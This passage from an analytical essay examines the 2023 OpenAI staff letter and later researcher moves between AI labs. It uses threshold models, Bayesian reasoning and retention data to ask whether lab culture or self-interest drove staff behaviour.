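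People with a stake in the outcome may have helped organize the protest. Shontell wrote that she understood one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the letter. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who fired Altman, testified that the board heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been an "evil coup". Both claims are secondhand, but if they are true, the staff heard a vivid account from one side while the other stayed silent, which would have made it easier to believe that everyone reasonable was signing.

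### A "culture of lying"

McCauley made the trial's most direct claim about OpenAI's culture in a video deposition played to the jury on 7 May 2026. She said Altman had fostered a "culture of lying and culture of deceit" that had spread to other OpenAI leaders. She said the board had been hearing about a "toxic culture" in which people copied his behavior. As an example, she said Altman had falsely claimed that OpenAI's legal department did not think the model GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review before its launch in India.

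Altman took the stand five days later and rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said.

Like McCauley, Murati testified against Altman, saying he had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. But the witnesses were not fully independent, because Sutskever had relied heavily on what Murati told him. He said in 2025 that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge in such matters. The jury did not settle the question either. It ruled against Musk because he had missed the deadline for suing, according to Feedbagel's *Elon Musk's combative cross-examination undermines his court testimony*.

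McCauley's claim that OpenAI had a culture of lying also goes further than the evidence about Altman. She would need to show that other leaders misled people because they had come to see it as normal, but nearly all the examples in press reports of the trial are about Altman. If she was right about the leaders, most staff may never have seen the lying, since few attended executive meetings. Murati did attend them and still signed, so the signatures are poor evidence that OpenAI's leaders were honest with one another.

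### Legal power and practical power

The directors had the right to dismiss Altman because the nonprofit they ran controlled the whole company. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. OpenAI's investors looked into suing the directors, but the directors reversed the decision themselves after the people they depended on turned against it.

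| Group | Formal power to choose the chief executive | What the group controlled in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Full | The title and the legal authority that goes with it |
| Staff | None | The knowledge needed to build and run the models |
| Microsoft | None | Computing power, funding and jobs for anyone who left |
| Other investors | None | The share sale and future money |

After firing Altman, the directors could not make 770 people work for his successor. OpenAI's founders had designed its structure to resist pressure from investors, and its formal rules did so. But OpenAI had also given its staff valuable shares and bought its computing power from a single large partner. These arrangements, which were also part of its structure, gave people without a vote a strong interest in who ran the company and the means to influence that decision.

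Microsoft's influence continued after the staff had won. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors if Altman returned and had vetoed at least two. He called this input suggestions. During the crisis he had told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". In court he said this referred to technology. Fortune (2023) described OpenAI as under Microsoft's "de-facto control". That seems too strong, since Microsoft had not known about the dismissal beforehand and could not reverse it alone.

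The board's decision might have lasted if the directors had prepared better. Sutskever told the court that his fellow directors had rushed the process, lacked experience and accepted poor legal advice. They could have given their reasons on the first day, chosen a successor who wanted the job and would not side with Altman, and spoken to Microsoft before it began hiring. They could also have waited a few weeks for the share sale to close, since many employees would then have had their money and less reason to panic. The episode therefore doesn't prove that a nonprofit board will always lose to staff with shares.

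Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly about who led them. If he had been right, the board's legal power would probably have been enough for it to prevail, despite the shares and Microsoft's computing power.

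## What near-unanimity can and cannot show

Very few OpenAI employees were willing to defend the directors. As the signatures approached their final count, the investor Paul Graham reasonably asked on X, "If 95% doesn't count as a vote of no confidence, what number would?" (quoted in Reason, 2023). The 97 percent signing rate is much weaker evidence of an unusually strong culture, because employees could have signed for several different reasons. Some people still interpret it that way, and Creator Economy's *OpenAI*, a newsletter article written just after the crisis, credits the company's "unique culture" with helping it survive.

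### Three motives that predict the same letter

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change your mind. You start with how likely you think each explanation is, multiply each figure by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, and rescale the results so they add up to 100 percent.

Suppose you think three motives are equally likely to have been the main one for most of OpenAI's staff. The chances in the third column are invented.

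| Main motive | Before the letter | Chance that at least 95 percent sign if this is the main motive | After the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loyalty | 33% | 80% | 31% |
| Financial interest | 33% | 90% | 35% |
| Fear of collapse | 33% | 85% | 33% |

The letter is weak evidence for any one of the three motives over the others, because all three made it likely. Someone who was 60 percent sure that loyalty was the motive, and split the remaining 40 percent equally between the other two, would be 58 percent sure after seeing the letter.

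The letter does count heavily against a fourth possibility, that most employees didn't care who ran OpenAI. If you started by giving each of the four explanations a 25 percent chance, and thought an indifferent staff had a 1 percent chance of producing such a letter, the probability of indifference would drop to 0.4 percent. Sutskever had expected something close to indifference when he voted to fire Altman, so the letter was informative for him.

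The 747 signatures are weak evidence of why employees signed, because the employees did not decide alone and nobody can predict signing rates precisely from motives. If each employee had decided alone, and we knew that 97 percent would sign if motivated by loyalty and 90 percent if motivated by money, the final count would favor loyalty by more than a trillion to one.

### A crowd of 100

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) examines choices that depend on how many other people have already made them, such as whether to join a riot or a strike. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she does.

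Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. There is one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the riot ends with one rioter because nobody is willing to be the second.

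Granovetter wrote that a newspaper would report the first event as the work of a crowd of radicals, and the second as a troublemaker breaking a window in front of solid citizens. He concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

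r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

If 60 percent have joined, everyone with a threshold of 60 percent or less will have joined by the next step. The process stops when a step adds nobody. Granovetter also tried a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, was just under 12.2, about six people rioted. When it was just above 12.2, nearly everyone did.

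Friendships can also affect who joins. Suppose someone will join only once at least 50 percent of a group has. If 48 of 100 people have joined, she stays out. But if 20 of the 100 are her friends, 15 of those friends have joined, and she gives each friend double weight, it seems to her that 63 of 120 have joined, or 52.5 percent, so she joins too. An OpenAI engineer could likewise have signed because most of her team had, even while the company-wide count was still low.

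If OpenAI's staff behaved like one of these crowds, a few more hesitant people at the start could have left the letter with only a dozen signatures. Commentators might then have written that Altman had little support, even though nearly all employees would have held the same opinions as they actually did.

### How the count grew on Monday

Some people at OpenAI had a threshold close to zero. Brockman, Pachocki, Sidor and another senior researcher, Aleksander Madry, quit on the Friday of the firing, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. VentureBeat reported that the first twelve names on the letter were those of high-ranking employees.

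| Monday 20 November 2023 | Signatures | Share of 770 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Before 6 a.m. | 505 | 66% |
| Afternoon | 700 | 91% |
| About 5:10 p.m. Eastern time | 734 | 95% |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% |

Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) attributes the first figure to the journalist Kara Swisher and reports that she put the total staff at 700, not 770. The count passed 600 and then 700 during the day. The 5:10 p.m. figure is from Martha, in *Over 700 OpenAI Employees Threaten to Resign Unless Board Steps Down*. These numbers are approximate, and Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still gave "at least 725" the next day.

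The count could have risen because each signature encouraged others, or because people who had already made up their minds were waking up and reading their messages. Signing began at about 2 a.m., according to Creator Economy. Granovetter discusses a similar problem from Max Weber. When it starts to rain and people in a street put up their umbrellas, they may all be reacting to the rain and not to one another. Granovetter writes that the threshold model is of little interest if most people's choices don't depend on anyone else's.

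The published counts also start too late to settle this. In the model, the first few people decide whether anything happens, but about 500 people had already signed by the time the press had the letter.

To test the model, a researcher would need to know when each person signed and how many signatures that person could see at the time. It would also help to know when each employee first received the letter, and from whom. Without the time of receipt, someone who slept until 9 a.m. and signed at once would look like someone who had waited for 600 colleagues to sign. The document's editing history might contain some of these times, because the letter seems to have been signed in Google Docs. Brockman later said that the number of people signing temporarily crashed it, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*.

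Even a perfect record of the order of signing would not be enough, because a researcher can always find a set of thresholds that fits it. Granovetter calls inferring thresholds this way tautological unless they then help to predict something else. He describes David Dozier's study of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how women's thresholds related to their circumstances, then predicted how many women in the other five would adopt family planning. His predictions were much better than standard ones when he could explain more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when he could not. A researcher could similarly use some of OpenAI's teams to predict signing in the others.

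Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than those with tenure, because they have more to lose if few others join. Similarly, we would expect OpenAI employees on work visas to have signed the letter later than colleagues on the same teams, even if nearly all of them eventually signed.

### Signing without agreeing

An employee can also sign something she disagrees with. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) calls it preference falsification when people publicly express a preference that differs from their private one. He used the idea to explain why major revolutions surprise almost everyone. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly stronger can encourage some of them to speak up, and their example encourages others. *Now out of Never* applies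 this theory to the revolutions of 1989, arguing that East Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising.

By Monday morning at OpenAI, supporting Altman was the safe opinion. Nearly all 770 employees could have signed the letter even if, say, only 450 wanted him back, 200 did not mind either way and 120 preferred to let the board's decision stand, as long as the last two groups expected trouble for refusing. Each of the 120 would then have concluded from the list of signatures that she was almost alone in her view.

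The possibility of pressure weakens even the letter's evidence against indifference. If pressure raised the chance that an indifferent staff would produce such a letter from 1 percent to 20 percent, the probability of indifference in the earlier example would be 7 percent instead of 0.4 percent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign the letter, has said that colleagues were under pressure to sign, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. Mowshowitz also asks what people should conclude if OpenAI later froze out those who had refused. An employee who expected that would have had a reason to sign regardless of her views. But later retaliation, if there was any, would not prove that employees expected it when they signed.

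An employee could think poorly of Altman and still sign sincerely, though. The one who told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" still wanted him back, which is what the letter asked for. Preference falsification would mean signing while hoping that the board would win. If many people had done that, some would probably have admitted it after leaving OpenAI. Sutskever and Rosie Campbell criticized Altman in their testimony but gave other reasons for signing. They are only two of 747, and other former employees may prefer not to discuss it.

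### Threatening to leave and leaving

Employees who signed the letter could wait for the board's answer before deciding whether to resign, so signing committed them to very little.

The threat to quit could work even if most of the signatories would have stayed. If the directors believed that 200 of the 747 meant it, including the people who trained OpenAI's models, they had reason to give way. The count is therefore only an upper limit on how many signatories were ready to leave, and the true number could have been far lower. The Irish Times reported that the directors were at first prepared to test the staff's willingness to quit. They gave way before that happened, so the number who would have left is unknown.

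Dozens of employees went further than signing and announced internally on Sunday that they were quitting, according to a report by The Information cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI*. The report relied on one person, and announcing a resignation is easier to undo than starting another job. But most of those employees probably acted before they knew that nearly everyone would join them, so they took a larger risk than the 700th person to sign.

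Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, offered in a post to match the full pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who had "tendered their resignation" (quoted in Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*). Signing the letter was not enough to qualify. The number of researchers who resigned to accept such offers would be better evidence of commitment than the number of signatures, although those researchers might have been motivated by pay.

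### Culture as a means of coordination

Someone who believes in the power of culture can accept all this and still ask how the staff acted together so quickly. They learned at about 9 p.m. on Sunday that Shear would replace Altman, and about 500 had signed the letter by early morning. According to Briefly, Brockman recalled that employees canceled their Thanksgiving plans, gathered in homes around the Bay Area and packed into backyards to give speeches about what to do next. WBUR's *OpenAI is a threat to labor* (2023) describes the result as one of the most successful collective actions in tech.

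Money alone need not produce near-unanimity. Employees at many companies lose money when their directors make a bad decision, and most do nothing, partly because one person's protest changes so little. People who trust one another are more willing to protest first, because they expect their colleagues to follow. They also need less explanation, like the pairs in Weber and Camerer's experiment who could identify a picture by a single word. On Saturday night Altman posted that he loved the OpenAI team, and employees reposted it, so everyone could see how many colleagues were on his side.

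On this view, culture could have been decisive even if every employee signed for the money. Without trust in one another, the staff would have had the same shares and the same board, but they would not have acted together. Culture would therefore have had an independent effect on their conduct. This would not be evidence that they cared about safety or the mission, since people who trust one another can also act together to protect a share sale.

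However, OpenAI's staff were also unusually well placed to coordinate. Microsoft's offer was public and open to all of them, so each employee knew where the others could go. Their shares were also at risk at the same time, in a tender offer due to end at the beginning of December, according to Fortune (2023). Even strangers might coordinate if they faced the same loss by the same date and had the same way out. The executives also sided with the staff and could reach everyone through the ordinary chain of command.

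The order of events helps a little in separating trust from self-interest. The staff publicly backed Altman on Saturday, a day before Microsoft promised them jobs, so they did not need the promise to start acting together. But reposting a message required no sacrifice, and the share sale was already in danger, which gave them a financial reason to support him. They threatened to resign only after Microsoft made its offer, though they did so within hours. Trust may explain that speed, but they could threaten to resign because of the offer.

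A better test would be a company whose staff faced the same loss and had the same job offer but did not trust one another. The Google employees who protested against the Pentagon deal in 2026 are a poor substitute. They shared a purpose, but they faced no common financial loss, had no job offer from another employer and had fewer internal channels for organizing. Any of these differences could explain why such a small share of Google's staff signed.

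### Evidence that would separate the motives

OpenAI, or a researcher with access to its records, could learn much more by looking at who signed and when.

| Evidence | If loyalty dominated | If money dominated | If fear of collapse dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity held | Little difference | People with the most to lose sign first | Little difference |
| Tenure | People who had worked with Altman longest sign first | Tenure matters only because it brings more shares | Little difference |
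| Team | Teams close to Altman sign first | Teams with similar shareholdings sign at similar rates | Teams that could not do their work elsewhere sign first |
| Reasons for not signing | Distrust of Altman | Few shares, or a better offer | Confidence that OpenAI would survive without him |

Equity and tenure are hard to separate, because early employees usually have more shares and have also known the chief executive longer. It would be better to compare people who joined in the same month but have different amounts of equity, though they would often have different jobs.

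The final list is also less useful than an early one for testing whether shareholdings affected who signed. Only 23 people had not signed by the end of Monday. Suppose half of the 770 employees had large shareholdings and half had small ones, and that 8 of the 23 were in the first group and 15 in the second. The signing rates would be 98 and 96 percent, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. At 6 a.m., 265 people had yet to sign. If 290 of the first 505 signatures came from large shareholders and 215 from small ones, the rates would be 75 and 56 percent, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of that gap might still come from who was awake or where people were at the time.

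Evidence about who signed early could change the odds of each explanation in a way that the total number of signatures cannot. Suppose employees with almost no shares signed as early as those with shares worth millions of dollars. If the chance of that happening was 60 percent if employees signed out of loyalty, 10 percent if they signed out of financial interest and 50 percent if they feared the company would collapse, the probability of financial interest would drop from 35 to 9 percent. Loyalty would rise to 48 percent and fear to 43, so those two would still be hard to tell apart. To separate them, a researcher could ask former employees privately whether they would have signed if the board had hired a chief executive who could clearly keep the company together.

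The people who did not sign are also worth interviewing, because their reasons may not fit a simple category such as support for the board. According to Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner agreed that the board should resign, but objected that the letter did not demand an independent board to replace it. The letter did ask for two new independent directors, so he presumably wanted stronger guarantees.

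## Who joins, stays and leaves: separating staff from culture

Within a year of the 2023 letter, most OpenAI employees were new. The company had added nearly 1,000 people since Altman's firing, for a total of about 1,700, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. When a lab's staff changes this fast, its conduct can change even if no individual behaves differently. Differences in who applies to each lab also make labs harder to compare, since Anthropic may act cautiously mainly because cautious people apply to work there.

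### Culture can work through hiring

One way to control for differences in staff is to compare similar people at different labs, such as researchers who were equally worried about AI before they joined. But this can also remove part of the effect of culture.

Suppose Lab A tests its models for 10 weeks and Lab B for 4. Two weeks of the six-week gap come from norms at Lab A that affect anyone who works there, and the other four come from its more cautious staff. Three of those four exist because Lab A's culture attracted cautious applicants, and one because the lab is in a city where many safety researchers live. Comparing similar people at the two labs would therefore show a cultural effect of only two weeks. If Lab A lost its culture, that would be the right estimate of the testing lost next month. After the staff had turned over, the loss would be five weeks, because cautious applicants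 would have stopped coming.

Structure attracts people too. If the cautious applicants came for Lab A's shares or its computing power, we shouldn't attribute the three weeks to culture. So it matters why people joined as well as who they are.

A departure can also change how those who stay behave. An engineer who will question a launch only if five colleagues do so may keep quiet once one of the five has resigned. The team's norm of questioning launches is then weaker, even though her own views haven't changed.

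### Following people who change employer

Economists faced a similar problem with wages. A firm with high average pay may be generous to everyone, or it may employ people who would earn a lot anywhere. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, studied over one million French workers at more than 500,000 firms and split each worker's pay into four parts:

pay = person + firm + measurable characteristics + remainder

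The person part stays with a worker from job to job. The firm part is what an employer adds to anyone's pay. The measurable characteristics include education. If a worker changes firms and nothing else about her changes, the change in her pay shows the difference between the two firm parts.

Abowd and colleagues found that differences between people explained more of the variation in pay than differences between firms did. Differences between people accounted for about 90 percent of the wage gaps between industries and about 75 percent of the extra pay at larger firms. High-paying industries mostly employed people who would have earned more elsewhere too. Researchers could use the same method to study caution, though caution may not work like pay.

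Suppose a researcher spends 20 percent of her time on safety at a lab where that is the norm. She moves to a lab where the norm is 50 percent, and her share rises to 40. The labs differ by 30 points and she changed by 20, so two-thirds of the gap comes from the workplace and the remaining third from differences between the people each lab employs.

The most important assumption is that a change in her views didn't cause the move. If she had already decided to spend 40 percent of her time on safety and looked for a lab that would let her, the new lab's norms had no influence on her, but the calculation would still give two-thirds. The calculation is also wrong if the new lab hired her for a job with more safety work, or if the same move would affect other researchers very differently.

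A researcher could check whether people's time on safety was already rising before they moved. People who moved because of a layoff or a partner's job would be better evidence than people who chose the lab for its values. The researcher could also look at people who left the careful lab for the other one. If the workplace is responsible, their safety work should fall by about 20 points, unless they keep the habits they learned.

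Even if all these assumptions hold, two-thirds is the effect of the whole workplace, not only its culture. The new lab may also give safety researchers more compute or promote them faster. In the earlier equation, following the same person removes P but leaves S and R mixed with C. Studying moves between two teams at one company, with the same pay and similar access to chips, would come closer to isolating culture.

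The method also needs many moves. Borovičková and Shimer (2019), in *High Wage Workers Work for High Wage Firms*, applied the 1999 approach to Austrian data and found no tendency for high-wage workers to work at high-wage firms. Their own method, designed for data with few observations per worker and firm, gave a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6. With few observations, overestimating what a firm adds to pay means underestimating what its workers add, and these errors make the correlation look weaker than it is. A study of AI labs would have far fewer moves, so it could easily miss a tendency for cautious people to work at cautious labs.

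### The safety researchers who left OpenAI

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), resigned in May 2024, just after Ilya Sutskever. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He later joined Anthropic, but his move can't show whether Anthropic makes people more careful, because he had already left OpenAI over a disagreement about safety.

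Leike blamed OpenAI's culture, but part of his complaint concerned resources. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing power to the Superalignment team that he and Sutskever led, but he said the team had been "struggling for compute", Lawfare reported. A lack of computing power can stop research even when colleagues value it. Culture could still be the reason for the shortage, since leaders with different values might have kept the pledge.

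Many others left that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, estimated in August that nearly half the staff who once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI also reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). In October Miles Brundage resigned as head of the AGI Readiness team, which OpenAI then disbanded. He had been one of the first to sign the letter for Altman's return.

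If Kokotajlo's estimate is roughly right, safety staff left much faster than OpenAI's employees usually did. Nearly half of them left within months, whereas by one count about a third of OpenAI's earlier recruits had left after two years. Factors that affect all employees, such as the value of OpenAI's shares, can't explain that difference. The safety researchers had something specific to object to, but they also had an obvious alternative employer in Anthropic.

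Like the exit of Anthropic's founders in 2020, these departures make it harder to compare OpenAI's culture over time. If OpenAI paid less attention to safety in 2025 than in 2023, that may be only because the most careful people had left.

### Jumper, Shazeer and the attraction of shares

The best-known moves of 2026 have no evident connection to safety. In June John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Demis Hassabis for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, announced he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. The same week Noam Shazeer, co-lead of Gemini, said he was joining OpenAI. In their statements in Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*, both praised their colleagues at Google without mentioning safety.

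Jumper had spent his last months at Google on AI coding tools. He may have wanted to return to science, or to work on coding at a lab that was better at it, but he has not said what he will do at Anthropic. Shazeer left for OpenAI, where he leads research on model design, less than two years after Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him and his team back from his start-up. *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* (Hindustan Times) reports complaints from former employees that Google's researchers must navigate internal politics to get computing power. A researcher could therefore prefer OpenAI for structural reasons.

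In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), five current and former DeepMind staff attributed the wave of exits to cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration at falling behind, low morale, and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both expected to go public. One former engineer said people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The engineer was complaining about the lab's identity, though Google changed that identity by giving DeepMind a new mandate. The staff in these reports don't say that anyone left because Google was careless, except for a few who resigned over military work.

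Where people went helps a little in weighing these reasons. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Meta has been public since 2012, so the hope of a lucrative listing can't explain why so many chose it. That hope also doesn't explain why Anthropic attracted more people than OpenAI, unless they expected Anthropic's shares to rise faster. Anthropic's culture might be the reason, but the company was also adding staff faster and so had more jobs to offer.

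Anthropic's listing in November 2026 allows a better test of why researchers join it. New recruits now get shares at a market price, while OpenAI can still offer pre-listing shares. If many DeepMind researchers went to Anthropic mainly for pre-listing shares, more of those leaving DeepMind should now choose OpenAI. If they still prefer Anthropic, something else attracts them, though that could be its models or compute as easily as its values.

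### What retention figures measure

People often cite retention as evidence that Anthropic has a strong culture. The figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm whose career database covers more than 650 million people, and Zeki Data, a British firm that compiles career data from public information about research and engineering staff.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
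| Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% |
| Hires per departure (Zeki) | 22 in 2025 | 5.7 in 2025 | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | 152% | 97% | 27% |

SignalFire's (2025) retention rates cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic was tiny for much of that time, with about 40 staff in 2022. If its figure covers 100 recruits, chance alone could easily move it by 8 points in either direction. Its lead over DeepMind would then be too small to mean anything, though its lead over OpenAI would probably be real.

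DeepMind's retention rate also weakens the case that retention measures a culture of caution. The lab kept almost as large a share of its recruits as Anthropic did, during years when it was merging with Brain and moving toward products.

Hires per departure is even harder to interpret because it depends heavily on growth. Two labs with 1,000 employees each might both lose 100 people a year. If one grows by 152 percent that year, it hires 1,620 people, or about 16 for each departure. If the other grows by 27 percent, it hires 370, or fewer than 4 for each departure. By this measure, the first lab seems four times better at keeping its employees, even though employees at both labs are equally likely to leave.

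According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. SignalFire's researchers expected some of this because Anthropic was the "hot new startup", but thought the scale was striking. Because the flow is so lopsided, few people have moved from Anthropic to its rivals, and a researcher would need to study those people to check whether caution fades when someone leaves.

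In 2025 Amodei refused to match the enormous offers Meta was making to AI researchers, and most of Anthropic's staff stayed anyway. But Anthropic's valuation then rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to about $2 trillion at its listing. Ignoring newly issued shares, an employee with $2 million of stock at the earlier price had more than $10 million nine months later. Someone who expected even part of that rise could have stayed for the money. Now that employees can start to sell, how many stay after their shares have made them rich will be better evidence of what keeps them there.

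### One letter, several labs

On 28 July 2026, staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown now. More than 1,200 people had signed when Fortune (2026) reported on it, and 1,324 had signed by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Because employees of rival labs could sign the same text in the same week, the letter allows a rough comparison of their views.

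Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes figures from Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The last row probably overstates DeepMind's share. The headcount appears to cover only DeepMind, but a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud.

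Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. A different mix of jobs could explain some of the difference, but probably not all. If 15 percent of researchers and 1 percent of everyone else signed at both companies, researchers would have to make up 63 percent of Anthropic's staff and 16 percent of OpenAI's to produce the observed rates. That seems unlikely, since SignalFire (2026) found that the leading labs' mix of jobs increasingly resembles that of large technology companies.

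Leaders may have made a difference too. Both companies endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed it, but at Anthropic the chief executive and several co-founders signed. An employee might find it easier to sign after her chief executive has, or might want to please him. About a quarter of the signatories on akrolsmir's copy were anonymous, which suggests that some people worried about being seen to sign.

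The letter's mild wording also limits what readers can infer from a signature. Mowshowitz praised it for letting people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could destroy civilization, complained that it was "softpedaling". The signatories could therefore range from people who want a contingency plan to people who are terrified. The more than 90 percent who had not signed did not necessarily disagree, because this count dates from the day the letter came out.

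Moves between the labs could account for much of the gap without anyone changing their mind. Leike, for example, signed as an Anthropic employee. Suppose 100 of Anthropic's signatories had come from OpenAI and would have signed there too. If they had never moved, Anthropic's rate would have been 8.2 percent and OpenAI's 4.3 percent, a gap of 3.9 points instead of 6.5.

A researcher could go further because 867 of the people on akrolsmir's copy gave their names, and many have public career histories. Anthropic and OpenAI both recruit more people from Google than from any other company, according to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. The researcher could compare former Google employees at Anthropic with those at OpenAI, and check whether the gap between the two groups is wider among people who have been in their new jobs longer. If the gap is as wide among people who arrived last month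 as among those who arrived two years ago, selection is the likelier explanation. A gap that widens with time in the job would be consistent with the workplace changing people's views, but only if Anthropic's earlier recruits were no more worried when they joined than its recent ones. Those who joined in 2022, when few people outside the field had heard of Anthropic, may well have been more worried.
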